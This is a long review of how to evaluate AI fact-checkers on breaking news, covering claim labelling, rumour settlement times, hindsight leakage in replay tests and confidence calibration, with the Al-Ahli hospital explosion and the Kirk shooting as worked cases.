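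LiveFact creates "Ambiguous" claims by instructing o4-mini to attach something unverifiable to a real event, such as a private motive, an unproved cause or a small unrecorded gesture. One claim is that China delayed a spacecraft docking by 45 minutes so that it would coincide with the television news. Later reporting is unlikely to settle that. LiveFact therefore uses the same label for claims that nobody can verify yet and claims that probably nobody ever will. A model might also learn to spot the second kind from its wording, since claims about hidden motives would usually be "Ambiguous" regardless of the evidence.

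The line between "Fake" and "Ambiguous" is also unclear. Of the 1,390 claims labelled "Fake" on the headline day, GPT-5.2 called 83.2% fake and only three real, answered "Ambiguous" to 147, and gave no verdict on 83. Xu and colleagues attribute the "Ambiguous" answers and missing verdicts to excessive caution.

One of their examples is a claim that a senior American diplomat had privately demanded that Israel free exactly 200 Palestinian prisoners. GPT-5.2 chose "Ambiguous", saying that the coverage did not clearly support the claim. The researchers count this answer as an error and say that official minutes in the evidence contradict the claim. But LiveFact keeps only the title, source and date of each page, to respect copyright, and headlines can hardly rule out a private demand. If GPT-5.2 saw only the titles, "Ambiguous" was a reasonable answer, and the same may be true of some of the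 other 146.

The paper's own authors reviewed every claim in at least three rounds, and over 90% of the material passed. They discarded and replaced any item on which they could not agree. The answer key therefore has fewer claims that divide careful readers than the news does, and those are often the claims that users most want checked.

### Rules for settling a claim

Xu and colleagues knew the intended verdict for each claim because their software had generated the claim to fit it. A claim from a real user comes with no verdict, so an evaluator has to settle it, which means deciding under stated rules whether it has proved true, false or undecidable. The evaluator should write the rules before the answers come in, because they might otherwise be tempted to choose the source or date that makes the results look tidy.

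*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (Niwa, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) describes unusually explicit rules. The researchers began with 85 questions about misleading information that had circulated on Japanese social media. Eleven language models supplied the answers, two for each question, and the researchers extracted 1,913 claims to check.

They first split each answer into single claims that a reader could check independently. An answer about calling an ambulance in Japan, for example, might be right about the number to dial and wrong about whether there is a fee. They also recorded how much each claim mattered. Only a quarter of the claims directly answered the question. All six models they tested as fact-checkers were less accurate on those claims than on the supporting details, a difference that an average over all the claims would have hidden.

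Next, they gave each claim a reference time, such as 15 February 2026, and judged whether the claim was true at that time. Before searching, they also fixed a list of 1,397 acceptable web domains, including those of government bodies, newspapers and listed companies. They left out two fact-checking sites because an article there might give away the verdict.

Three annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. They had a separate label for statements that can't be true or false, such as opinions. They found that 29% of the claims lacked enough information and 9% could not be evaluated. The work cost about $7.50 per claim. When two more people relabelled 50 claims, all the truth labels agreed in 94% of cases. These two people were given the passages the original annotators had used, so their agreement shows that the passages were clear, but not that the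 annotators had found the right ones.

Breaking news would require changing two of these rules. The first is the source list. A list of reputable institutions would have accepted every official who wrongly reported an arrest after the Kirk shooting, so an evaluator would also need to ask how each source got its information.

The second is the way Niwa and colleagues combine labels. If one annotator finds support for a claim and the other two find too little information, the claim counts as supported, because the first annotator has found a page as evidence. This works when the others have overlooked the page. In a crisis, all three may have read Patel's post and disagreed about whether it was enough evidence. The rule would then let the most easily convinced annotator decide. Experienced journalists can disagree about this too, so the evaluator should record the split instead of reporting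 only a single label.

A breaking-news test also needs one or more fixed dates for marking claims. The evaluator could mark every claim after a day, a week and six months, and report the results for each date. Without fixed dates, the evaluator could stop looking for evidence on one claim after an hour and wait months for another.

### The explosion at Al-Ahli hospital

At 6:59 pm on 17 October 2023, an explosion killed and injured many people in the grounds of al-Ahli hospital in Gaza City, where families were sheltering from Israeli strikes. Soon afterwards, the New York Times ran the large headline "Israeli Airstrike Hits Gaza Hospital, Killing 500, Palestinian Health Ministry Says" (Poynter, 2023). The newspaper later removed the word "strike", according to headlines collected by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security. It then changed the headline again to say that each side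 blamed the other.

Six days after the explosion, the newspaper's editors wrote that the early coverage had relied too heavily on claims by Hamas and had not made clear that nobody could immediately verify them.

The first headline accurately reported the ministry's claim. But an evaluator who accepted the New York Times as a source might still have marked the claim of an Israeli airstrike as true that evening. To prevent this, the rules should state that a report of someone's claim doesn't confirm the claim.

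The headline also combined several claims. These became clearer at different rates, and some are still unsettled. Human Rights Watch (2023) published an investigation on 26 November, based on videos, photographs, satellite images and interviews with five witnesses. It concluded that an apparent rocket, of a kind that Palestinian armed groups commonly use, had struck a paved area in the hospital compound. It judged a large air-dropped bomb "highly unlikely" because of the sound, the fireball and the small crater. But its investigators could not visit the site, and nobody had published a picture of the munition's remains. They called for further investigation to establish who had launched it.

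| Part of the claim | Evidence label that evening | Outcome label |
|---|---|---|
| An explosion hit the hospital grounds | True | True |
| It killed at least 500 people | Cannot yet be determined | False, since even the health ministry later gave 471 |
| A large air-dropped bomb caused it | Cannot yet be determined | False if "highly unlikely" is enough, otherwise undecidable |
| Israel was responsible | Cannot yet be determined | Undecidable on the published evidence |

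The death toll remains uncertain even after rejecting the figure of 500. The health ministry reported 471 deaths, while the director of al-Shifa hospital, which received the victims, estimated about 250. American intelligence agencies estimated between 100 and 300. Human Rights Watch could not confirm the ministry's count and considered it out of proportion to the visible damage. An evaluator could mark "more than 100 people died" as correct with some confidence, but would have to leave any exact figure open.

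The deadline matters a great deal here. JURIST's *Suspicions Shroud Al-Ahli Hospital Blast Probes*, published on 23 October 2023, describes an Associated Press analysis that concluded an errant rocket probably hit the hospital. The analysis relied mainly on Al Jazeera footage that seemed to show a rocket breaking up in the air just before the explosion. An evaluator whose rules accepted a major news agency's analysis could have settled the cause within a week of the explosion.

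The object in that footage appears to have been an Israeli interceptor missile. *Israeli Disinformation*, a reconstruction by Forensic Architecture, a research group that uses 3D models, traced it from two camera positions and placed its explosion 5 km above the ground and 5.7 km from the hospital. Falling fragments would have needed 31 seconds to reach the ground, but the hospital explosion came eight seconds after the missile exploded. Human Rights Watch also thought the object was probably an interceptor and too far away to be responsible. It still considered a rocket the likely cause, but based on other evidence.

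Forensic Architecture disputes part of that evidence too. Human Rights Watch attributed the fires in the car park to unburnt rocket fuel, but Forensic Architecture tracked the seventeen visible rockets in the barrage the Israeli military had blamed and calculated that all of them had used up their fuel in flight. That is a serious objection to the explanation that one of those rockets caused the fire, but it doesn't establish what hit the hospital, and the group itself calls the event "inconclusive".

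Written criteria would at least specify what evidence could settle the cause. The most useful evidence would be the remains of the munition, which Human Rights Watch believes the Gaza authorities collected. A Hamas official promised to show them to the world, but another senior Hamas figure later said the missile had "dissolved like salt in the water". An evaluator could write in advance: "Settle the cause if independent experts examine remains from the site, or if investigators with access to it publish their evidence. Otherwise, mark the claim undecidable at the deadline."

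Once a claim is undecidable, an evaluator can't mark a chatbot's verdict on it right or wrong, but can still apply the evidence label. On the evening of 17 October, a chatbot had no adequate basis for blaming either Israel or Islamic Jihad, the Palestinian group that Israel accused. An evaluator can mark either answer as unjustified without knowing who was responsible.

### How long rumours take to settle

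Al-Ahli is an extreme case, and many rumours are settled within a day. In *Analysing How People Orient to and Spread Rumours in Social Media*, Zubiaga, Liakata and colleagues (2015) studied how long this took on Twitter for nine news stories, including the Charlie Hebdo shooting in Paris and a hostage siege in Sydney. The study was part of the PHEME project. Journalists picked out rumours from widely shared tweets and, once the facts of each event were clear, marked each rumour as true, false or still unverified. Where they could, they also identified the tweet that settled it.

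The median true rumour took about two hours to settle, and the median false one took more than fourteen. Of the 330 conversation threads in the sample, 159 were about rumours that proved true, 68 were about rumours that proved false, and 103 (31%) were about rumours that remained unverified.

One likely reason for the difference is that an official announcement can confirm a true rumour at once, whereas disproving a false one often requires finding out what really happened. Nobody could be certain that Mallinson was innocent just because the police had not named him, and his innocence became clear when they named someone else.

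The medians probably understate the wait. The journalists found a settling tweet for only 129 of the 227 threads about true or false rumours. Some of the others may have settled outside Twitter, or after the researchers had stopped collecting. The medians also leave out the rumours that never settled. Several threads often concerned the same rumour, so the settling times come from only 41 separate stories. The figures are a rough guide to how long an evaluator should wait, and they come from a platform that has changed greatly in the decade since.

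True rumours settle so much faster than false ones that stopping a test early distorts its results. Suppose that 70 of 100 rumours are true and 30 are false, roughly the proportions among the settled PHEME threads. After fourteen hours, nearly all of the true rumours will have settled, but only about half of the false ones. An evaluator who marked the settled rumours at that point would have about 70 true ones and 15 false ones. A chatbot that rated every rumour true would score 82% on those, but 70% on all 100.

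Waiting longer reduces this bias, but every test has to end. An evaluator can show the remaining bias by reporting how many claims were still unresolved at each deadline and comparing chatbots' answers on those claims with their answers on the rest.

Under PHEME's labels, each rumour also stays unverified until one tweet settles it for good. The labels can't record an announcement like Patel's, which appeared to settle a claim and was then withdrawn. A breaking-news test would need to record both the announcement and its withdrawal, since a chatbot might reasonably have changed its answer twice.

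### What happens when unsettled claims are dropped

Many tests keep only claims that have a clear answer. *RealFactBench* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) contains about 6,000 claims from fact-checking sites and earlier collections, all labelled true or false. The researchers used language models to help screen the claims and removed those that the models consistently rated as uncheckable. The models under test could still answer "Unknown", and the paper reports how often each one did.

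On claims about news events, the rate of "Unknown" answers ranged from 14.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 35.8% for Llama-3.1-70B. In the results table, a lower rate counts as better. Yang and colleagues note that a high rate may reflect sensible caution, but their test cannot show whether it does. Every claim has a known answer, so "Unknown" never matches the key and counts against a model even if it was right to say that it lacked the evidence.

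Suppose a test has 100 claims and 31 of them are never settled, the same share as in PHEME. Two chatbots each get 80% of the other 69 claims right. The first also gives confident verdicts on the 31 open claims, while the second says that nobody knows. If the evaluator drops the open claims, both chatbots score 80%. If the evaluator keeps them and counts withholding a verdict as correct, the first scores about 55% and the second about 86%. The evaluator can also choose how heavily to penalise unfounded verdicts, but only if the open claims stay in the test.

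Keeping the unresolved claims also lets the evaluator calculate how much the missing facts could change a chatbot's score. The first chatbot gave verdicts on all 100 claims. If its verdicts on the 31 unresolved claims all prove wrong, its accuracy will be 55%, and if they all prove right, it will be 86%. A score of 80% therefore depends heavily on the claims the evaluator left out.

### Labels that age

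The correct label for a claim may change even after the claim is settled. Jiang, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *When Benchmarks Age*, examined five widely used sets of factual questions released between 2017 and 2023. They selected the questions whose answers can change over time and used a search system to find the current answers. By July 2025, between 24% and 64% of the stored answers to these questions no longer matched the current ones. One answer key still listed China as the world's most populous country, although India had overtaken it.

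Outdated answer keys count correct answers as errors. GPT-4o mini gave a current answer that the old key marked wrong on 17% to 24% of the time-sensitive questions, depending on the set, so a model whose training data ended in 2019 might have scored better.

The amount of ageing is less certain than these figures suggest. When the researchers checked a sample of the search system's answers by hand, about one in ten did not reflect the evidence it had found. The highest figure, 64%, comes from a set of yes-or-no questions, and it seems unlikely that most of those answers reversed in six years. Some of the apparent changes are probably search errors. The China and India example is clear enough, though, and Jiang and colleagues found that researchers were citing these old tests more often each year.

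Labels for breaking news can become outdated within hours. "The death toll is 12" may be true at noon and false by three o'clock. The simplest remedy is to use a reference time, as Niwa and colleagues do, but make it precise to the minute, as in "At noon, officials had confirmed 12 deaths." That claim stays true even if officials confirm more deaths later. Without the time, an evaluator marking answers a month later may penalise a chatbot for giving a figure that was correct when it answered.

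Rewording can't help when the facts stay the same but people's knowledge of them changes. After the Al-Ahli explosion on 17 October 2023, for example, the best account of the Al Jazeera footage changed. The evaluator should then issue a new version of the outcome labels, with a date and a reason for each change, and mark the saved answers again. Keeping the old version lets readers see whether a model's score rose because the model improved or because the labels changed.

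The evidence labels should normally stay as they were. A chatbot that relied on the Associated Press's analysis in October 2023 could not have used a reconstruction that nobody had yet made. An evaluator should change an evidence label only after finding a mistake, such as the annotators having missed a decisive page that was online before the cutoff.

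## Testing models on past crises without hindsight

A model asked today about the Al-Ahli explosion may draw on later investigations. A replay evaluation tests a model on a past event while withholding later information. Hindsight leakage occurs when some of that information still reaches the model, so its score partly reflects knowledge that nobody had at the time.

Researchers accept this risk because live tests are slow. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) calls live testing the ideal but points out that it can take months or years. A replay produces scores the same day because the correct labels are already known. Researchers can also repeat a replay for each new model, but they can't run a live test of the Kirk shooting on a model released a year later.

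Testing a model on a past crisis can make it look better than it is, as with the claim that Covid-19 was made in a laboratory. Facebook at first removed posts that made this claim, then allowed them again from 27 May 2021, when the idea had begun to attract serious attention. Lu and Setiawan (2026), in *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, point out that a model could reach the right verdict today by weighing the evidence of early 2020 or by recalling how the story developed. A single accuracy score doesn't show which of these the model did.

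Much of the research on leakage comes from forecasting, where a model estimates the probability of an event whose outcome the researchers already know. These studies use the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a model that always answers 50% scores 0.25.

### How later information gets in

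Models learn the outcomes of many past events from their training data, and telling them to ignore those outcomes works poorly. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) told nine models to use only what was known before January 2023, then asked them questions whose answers became known later. The models still did much better on events their training data covered than on later events. The instruction closed only 48% of this performance gap.

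The older events might have been easier to predict, so the researchers also compared two models on the same questions from the last quarter of 2024. DeepSeek-V3.2, whose training data ran to about the end of that year, had a Brier score of 0.136 (lower is better). GPT-5.1, whose training data ended in September, scored 0.204. On questions from after both cutoffs, GPT-5.1 did slightly better.

Testing a model only on events after its stated knowledge cutoff is safer, but the stated date can be wrong. Paleka and colleagues tested a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023. When they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the date and place of a meeting that month between Joe Biden and Xi Jinping. They concede that it may have guessed, since the press had discussed the visit in October. They suggest leaving a margin of a few months or, more strictly, using only events after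 the model's release. Either rule leaves few claims to test. *The Automatic Verification of Image-Text Claims (AVerImaTeC) Shared Task* (2026) describes a competition in which only 22 test claims were later than Gemini 2.5 Pro's cutoff.

A new claim can also concern old facts. In December 2025, fact-checkers examined a story that an English town had cancelled its fireworks so that a walrus could sleep, but the cancellation dated from 2022. *Novel Claim or Déjà Vu?* (He, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 901 claims from late 2025. The models wrote fact-checks from memory, and the researchers compared the evidence in them with the evidence in professional fact-checks. For 17% to 29% of the claims, depending on the model, the evidence matched closely enough for the claim to count as contaminated. Macro-F1 was up to 11.34 points higher on these claims than on the rest. The ranking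 also differed, with Gemini 3 Flash first on the contaminated claims and GPT-5.2 first on the others.

A model can judge some contaminated claims without hindsight. One such claim was that Barron Trump, the American president's son, had announced a run for the Senate in 2028. A model could doubt this without searching because he would be too young to serve, which anyone could have known at the time. Evaluators should remove such claims when testing a model's searching, but keep them when testing whether its answers were justified.

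Search is the other main way hindsight can reach a model. It can return pages published after the claim, or pages with an early date that have changed since. El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, searched for material from before November 2021 on North Korean missile tests. The results included a database first published in 2017 that listed launches from 2023, and a 2016 article whose text was unchanged but whose "related articles" box mentioned a launch in December 2023. A model can also learn from what a page omits. If a timeline of conflict between the United States and Iran runs to 2025 and mentions no war, the model can infer that there was none.

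The order of search results can also reflect later events. When Paleka and colleagues searched for "jan 6" and limited the results to before 2020, they included an article on how the Electoral College works. January 6 had no strong connection with American elections until the attack on the Capitol in 2021.

Fact-check articles are especially damaging to such tests because they state the verdict, and copies spread to other sites. In *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation*, Glockner, Hou and Gurevych (2022) found one such copy on Pinterest. According to that copy, a report that the country singer Merle Haggard had left his estate to an LGBT group was fake news.

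The choice of questions can reveal the answer before a model reads any evidence. "Will Queen Elizabeth live to be 100?" was an open question in 2021. But a model that knows it is being tested in 2025 can work out that the answer must be no, because a yes could not be confirmed until 2026, when she would have turned 100. Paleka and colleagues also cite a question about whether a body would be found in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. The question was generated from a news report, and nobody would have thought to ask it unless a body had been found there.

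One proposed remedy is to keep only questions for which every possible answer could have been confirmed by now. For rumours, this would remove many of the claims that remain unresolved. Drawing the claims from a list saved during the event avoids the problem and keeps the unresolved claims.

### When there is nothing yet to find

Removing all later evidence may leave nothing that contradicts a false claim. Glockner and colleagues argued this in 2022, using the example of a claim that half a million sharks could be killed to make Covid-19 vaccines. Before fact-checkers examined it, no credible source had any reason to publish that vaccine production would not kill sharks. Fact-checkers refuted it by finding out why people believed it. The claim rested on the false assumption that the vaccines needed squalene, an oil harvested from sharks.

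The researchers studied how PolitiFact and Snopes had refuted 75 false or misleading claims. The fact-checkers found evidence that directly contradicted the claim in only 20 cases (27%). In 49, they had to trace the claim to its source, such as a misread law or a satirical article. In five, they rejected the claim because no trustworthy evidence supported it. The accusation that Michael Mallinson had shot Charlie Kirk was similar, because nobody would have published a denial before someone accused him.

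Earlier datasets hid this problem because they included later evidence. In MultiFC, a large collection of fact-checked claims, Glockner and colleagues found leaked evidence for 69.7% of the 16,244 misinformation claims. A model they trained on the PolitiFact claims was right about 59% of the time when a claim had leaked evidence and 26% when it did not. The two groups of claims had different mixes of verdicts, but the researchers confirmed the effect by testing the same claims with and without the leaked evidence.

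Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos (2023) tried to keep later evidence out of *AVeriTeC*, a dataset of 4,568 claims. Their annotators could search only for pages from before the claim, and saved the pages they used in the Internet Archive. A second annotator, who had not seen the fact-check, had to reach the same verdict from that evidence. The researchers call this protection "approximate". Google sometimes misdates pages, and when nobody knew a claim's date, the annotators used the date of the fact-check. About 6% of the answers in one part of the dataset came from fact-checking sites, mostly because another organisation had checked the claim earlier.

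QuanTemp++, a set of about 15,000 claims involving numbers, has stricter filters. V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, added a "before:" date to every search and blocked more than 150 fact-checking sites. But a language model wrote the search queries after reading the fact-checker's explanation. For example, one claim said that India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, broke election rules by holding a rally in Howrah on 6 April. The place and date of the voting cleared him, and the queries include "locations of Howrah voting". So even if the pages are old enough, the searches that found them relied on a completed fact-check.

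*VeriTaS* (Rothermel, Kornmann and colleagues, 2026) addresses the training data instead, by adding new claims every quarter. It contains 25,000 claims from 104 fact-checking organisations.

None of these changes can supply evidence that did not exist, so many claims in a realistic test should have the evidence label "cannot yet be determined". Only about 6% of AVeriTeC's test claims are labeled "not enough evidence", probably because journalists tend to publish a fact-check once they have found evidence.

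### How much hindsight adds to a score

Lu and Setiawan tried to measure the effects of training data and later web pages separately. They used AVeriTeC and QuanTemp++, keeping only claims with a clear true or false verdict.

To study the role of training data, researchers asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized Alibaba model, about each of 2,554 AVeriTeC claims without giving it any evidence. They then replaced names, places, dates and similar details with placeholders and asked again.

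| | Details shown | Details hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 71.0% | 67.8% |
| True claims recognised | 42.1% | 13.1% |
| False claims recognised | 84.6% | 93.7% |

Accuracy barely fell because the model began to label almost every claim false, and 68% of them were. It rated the claim that Kanye West was running for president in 2020 as certainly true when his name was shown and certainly false when it was hidden.

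Hiding details also makes a claim harder to judge for reasons unrelated to memory. As a control, the researchers repeated the test with GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before 97.5% of the claims were made. It recognised more of the true claims with the details hidden (68.6%) than with them visible (39.4%). They conclude that Qwen did worse with the details hidden mostly because it had been relying on remembered outcomes.

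The control is too weak to support that conclusion fully. GPT-2-XL is an old model that was less accurate than always answering "false", so it is a poor guide to how Qwen would behave without its memorized knowledge. Some of the altered claims also made no sense. The software labeled Covid-19 as a person, so one claim was that an unnamed country had developed a vaccine to fight an unnamed person.

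A further check gives the researchers stronger support. Hiding the details reduced Qwen's confidence about three times as much on true claims as on false ones, while GPT-2-XL's confidence changed by about the same amount on both. Qwen was evidently using something it had learned about the people and events, but some of that information may have been public before the claim.

To study web pages published after a claim, Lu and Setiawan first had to date the evidence, because AVeriTeC records only when the Internet Archive saved each page. They looked for a date in the web address, then in the page's metadata. If neither had one, they used the archive's date, but only to show that a page had existed before the claim. They then gave Qwen up to five of the most relevant pieces of evidence, drawn either from the whole dataset or only from pages they could date to the day of the claim or earlier.

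| AVeriTeC claims | Number | Accuracy, earlier evidence only | Accuracy, all evidence | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Some datable earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4% | 85.5% | 3.1 |
| No datable earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6% | 83.5% | 9.0 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2% | 84.4% | 6.3 |

Removing the later evidence therefore lowered the overall score by 6.3 points, but much of this drop did not come from losing hindsight. For the 1,361 claims in the second row, Qwen had no evidence in the restricted version and some in the unrestricted one. Only 7.7% of the evidence it received in the unrestricted version had a reliable date after the claim. Another 60% had no date or only a later archive date, so much of it may already have been online when the claim was made.

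Lu and Setiawan treat 3.1 points as the most that strict hindsight could explain. That limit applies only to the claims in the first row, because some of the 9.0-point gain in the second row may also come from pages published later.

On QuanTemp++, the same comparison showed a difference of only 0.05 points across 5,537 claims. The top five pieces of evidence were identical in both versions for 70% of the claims, compared with 19% on AVeriTeC. The evidence in QuanTemp++ was already filtered by date, which left little for Lu and Setiawan to remove, so the result doesn't show that Qwen can resist hindsight. The comparison also can't detect the effect of any page that someone edited later without changing its date, because the page appears in both versions.

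The researchers also trained a small classifier on Qwen's internal representation of each claim and tried to remove the remembered outcomes from it. They defined leakage as how much better the classifier's numbers predicted a description of later events than the evidence alone did. Using two numbers per claim instead of eight cut leakage from 0.168 to 0.046, but macro-F1 also fell from 0.607 to 0.577. A training penalty aimed directly at the outcomes worked less well. On AVeriTeC, leakage of about 0.03 remained whatever they tried, so they do not claim to have removed it.

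### Keeping later pages out

The easiest way to keep later information out of search results is to use the search engine's date filter, but it often fails. El Lahib and colleagues ran date-filtered searches for 393 forecasting questions on Google and 389 on DuckDuckGo, then had a language model check the results for later information. On Google, 71% of the questions had at least one page with a major leak, and 41% had a page that gave the answer outright. On DuckDuckGo, the figures were 81% and 55%.

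They then gave a model different groups of pages for 93 of the Google questions. Its Brier score was 0.242 with clean pages and 0.108 with pages that had major leaks. The effect on an ordinary test would probably be smaller, because they had chosen questions for which Google returned the answer. *OWE-Bench* (2026) reports a check on 150 questions from Polymarket, a betting site. With only a date filter, a model beat the market's prices by 0.052 in Brier score. With saved copies of pages from before the cutoff, it only matched them.

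Leaks are less common for recent events, since pages have had less time to change. For cutoffs in 2021, 46% of pages in the Google results contained later information, compared with 27% for cutoffs in 2025. But filtering by day is still too coarse for the first hours of a crisis.

Blocking fact-checking sites removes many pages that state the verdict, but not the copies on Pinterest or in newspapers. It can also remove evidence that was available at the time. Lead Stories published its check on the photograph of Mallinson on the day of the Kirk shooting, and a chatbot asked later that evening could properly have used it. Evaluators should block a fact-check only if it appeared after the evidence cutoff.

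A frozen archive contains pages saved before the cutoff, so later edits can't affect them. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) introduces FABench, a forecasting test with 20.1 million saved news pages and the last version of each relevant Wikipedia article before 1 July 2026. FABench ranks the archived pages using only word statistics from the archive, so a page can't rank higher because it became well known later.

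The archive has only the English pages its crawler saved, so FABench also searches the live web. A language model that sees neither the question nor the answer reads each live page and blocks it if it contains later information or its timing is unclear. In the runs that used only the live web, it blocked 16% of about 300,000 pages. A more thorough review of 3,087 pages found 14 that had passed but revealed later information. That is a low rate, but one such page can be enough to answer a question. The strict rule also blocks some legitimate pages, which in a crisis could include undated eyewitness posts.

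No archive can remove what a model learned in training, so FABench uses a question date later than the training cutoffs of all the models tested. It will need new questions as newer models appear.

### Checking what the model used

An evaluator can check for hindsight by dating the facts in a model's explanation rather than controlling the model's inputs. In *All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, Zhang, Chen and Stadie (2026) split each explanation into single statements and looked for the earliest date on which each was public. They also had the model answer again with different combinations of statements to estimate how much each one influenced the prediction. The leakage score is the share of total influence that comes from facts that became public after the prediction's cutoff date. If three statements have weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and only the first depends on such facts, the score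 is 50%.

The test used 827 questions whose outcomes became known after the training cutoffs of all three models, so any leaks had to come from search. Even with a date filter, later facts accounted for 16.7% to 18.5% of the influence on the models' answers. That share fell to between 2.7% and 4.2% when the model had to replace those facts and answer again from approved statements. On older questions, the same procedure cut leakage by 83% to 89% and lowered accuracy by at most 1.5 points.

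An audit can examine only what the model writes down. Li and colleagues found that 98.8% of the explanations from models trained for reasoning contained no reference to events after the cutoff, but those models had the largest unexplained advantage on events their training data covered. The model that writes the final answer from approved statements also retains everything it learned in training.

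Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *TEMPO*, trained two models to choose only facts from before a given date. Leakage of later information fell from 2–13% to 0.6–3.7%. The method starts from dates the model supplies. A separate program checks them, but a convincing wrong date could still get through.

Swapping real names for invented ones tests for memory without relying on the model's explanation. For LiveFact, the test with evidence sets from three dates, Xu and colleagues made a second version in which "Trump", for example, becomes "Wannetta". A language model changes the names in the claim, the evidence and the background note, so the reasoning required should stay the same. The researchers then calculate two figures:

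Overturn rate = number of verdicts that change ÷ number of claims

Contamination factor = (original score − score with invented names) × overturn rate × 100

Suppose a model checks 1,000 claims and gets 80% right with the real names and 74% with the invented ones. The swap turns 90 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right, so 120 verdicts change and the overturn rate is 0.12. With the scores written as fractions, the contamination factor is (0.80 − 0.74) × 0.12 × 100 = 0.72. A higher factor suggests that the model relies more on training data about the people and places.

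The factor can be close to zero even when many verdicts change, because changes in opposite directions cancel out. If 60 right answers became wrong and 60 wrong ones became right, the overturn rate would still be 0.12, but the factor would be zero. Evaluators should report both figures. They also need to ask the original questions twice, because some verdicts change between runs even when the names stay the same.

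Invented names don't always hide an event. A model could recognise the Kirk shooting from an account of a conservative activist shot while speaking at a university in Utah. Swapping names can also remove knowledge that a fact-checker could legitimately use, such as which officials have been wrong before. A large drop in the score after the swap is a good reason to suspect that the model relied on memory of the event, but a small drop doesn't rule that out.

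### What to replay and what to record live

Replays are best for comparing models, or different instructions to the same model, on the same evidence. An evaluator could supply the pages available at 4:30 pm on the day of the Kirk shooting, ask whether the gunman was in custody, then add Patel's correction and ask again. This would show whether a model trusts officials too readily and whether it changes its answer when officials correct themselves.

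However, the models must have been trained before the event. A model whose training data covers Tyler Robinson's arrest might reject the custody claim at 4:30 pm because that data shows the announcement was wrong. Its verdict would match the outcome label but not what the evidence justified at the time. Hindsight can therefore lower a model's score on evidence labels, even though it raises the score on outcome labels.

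Failures in a leaky replay can still be informative. If a model names Mallinson as the gunman even though its training data identifies Robinson, it has made the error despite having the benefit of hindsight. A correct answer from the same model would be little evidence of how it would have done on the day of the shooting, because the answer may have come from the training data.

Only live records can show what a chatbot told its users, whether it searched, and what its search returned at that moment. They are also the only reliable way to find out how often useful evidence was available to the search. Evaluators who save the returned pages along with the answers can use them in later replays without reconstructing old search results. Those replays will work only with models whose training data ends before the event, so evaluators will have to keep recording new crises.

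## Scoring how confident the answer was

Suppose that at 4:30 pm on the day of the Kirk shooting, two chatbots had accepted the claim that the gunman was in custody, one calling it probably true and the other certainly true. Both would have been wrong, but the second would have misled its users more. To score that difference, an evaluator needs a probability from each chatbot, and most replies don't contain one.

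To score confidence, the evaluator needs the probability that the claim is true. Chatbots often give their confidence in their verdict instead, which the evaluator has to convert. A verdict of "false" with 90% confidence means a 10% chance that the claim is true. A verdict of "cannot yet be determined" with 90% confidence can't be converted, so the evaluator should ask the chatbot separately how likely the claim is to be true.

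### Asking for a number

The simplest method is to ask for a probability along with the verdict. This works with any chatbot, but the numbers tend to be too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models, including GPT-4o, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on six sets of questions. The models' average confidence was 88%, but only 79% of their answers were correct.

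The size of the error depended on how hard the questions were. Most models were underconfident on easy science and reading questions, and overconfident on logic puzzles, where they got 58.6% right. In another test, the models guessed a person's age at death from their sex and current age, then gave the probability that the guess was within a set number of years. When the limit was one year, their average confidence was 34.2%, but the true probability, from official life tables, was 9.6%. Claims in the first hours of a crisis are hard to judge, so overconfidence is likely to be worse than on ordinary questions. Newer models may do better. In the life-expectancy test, the five reasoning models' average confidence was within a percentage point of their accuracy, while the six chat models' average confidence was almost 14 points too high.

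Fact-checking also differs from answering a question because the claim comes from someone else. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) gave five small open models an answer to a question and asked how likely it was to be correct. The models rated correct answers only 5.6 percentage points higher than plausible wrong ones, and in 22% of pairs they rated the wrong answer higher. They gave answers taken from unrelated questions an average rating of 18%. The models could recognise an absurd answer but could hardly tell a correct one from a plausible wrong one, and most rumours that spread are plausible. Consumer chatbots use much larger models and can search, so these figures may not apply to them.

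Searching can make overconfidence worse. *The Confidence Dichotomy* (Xuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) compared versions of a small Alibaba model on questions that all of them got wrong. On one set, average confidence in the wrong answers was 88% without search and 95% in a version trained to search, although the searching version was more accurate overall, at 43% against 16%. A chatbot might likewise become more confident that it has named the right suspect after finding ten pages that repeat the wrong name.

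The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model states. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) used equivalent prompts to ask two models again how confident they were in the same fixed answers. The stated confidence moved by 4 to 8 points on average. Evaluators should therefore publish the exact prompt and try a few alternatives. They should also report how many replies contained a usable number, because some do not (*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, 2026).

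### Reading hedging words

Ordinary replies express confidence in phrases such as "probably" or "reports suggest". To get numbers, evaluators can make the model choose from a fixed list of phrases with assigned probabilities. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses ten, including "Likely" for 60–70% and "Almost certain" for 90–100%. For replies in the model's own words, *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) collected people's ratings of many hedged statements and used them to build a program that converts hedges into scores.

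Such scores show what a reader would probably understand, but the model may not use the phrases consistently. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They told the models to hedge when uncertain, then measured how often repeated answers contradicted each hedged sentence. They assigned higher confidence to phrases whose sentences were contradicted less often.

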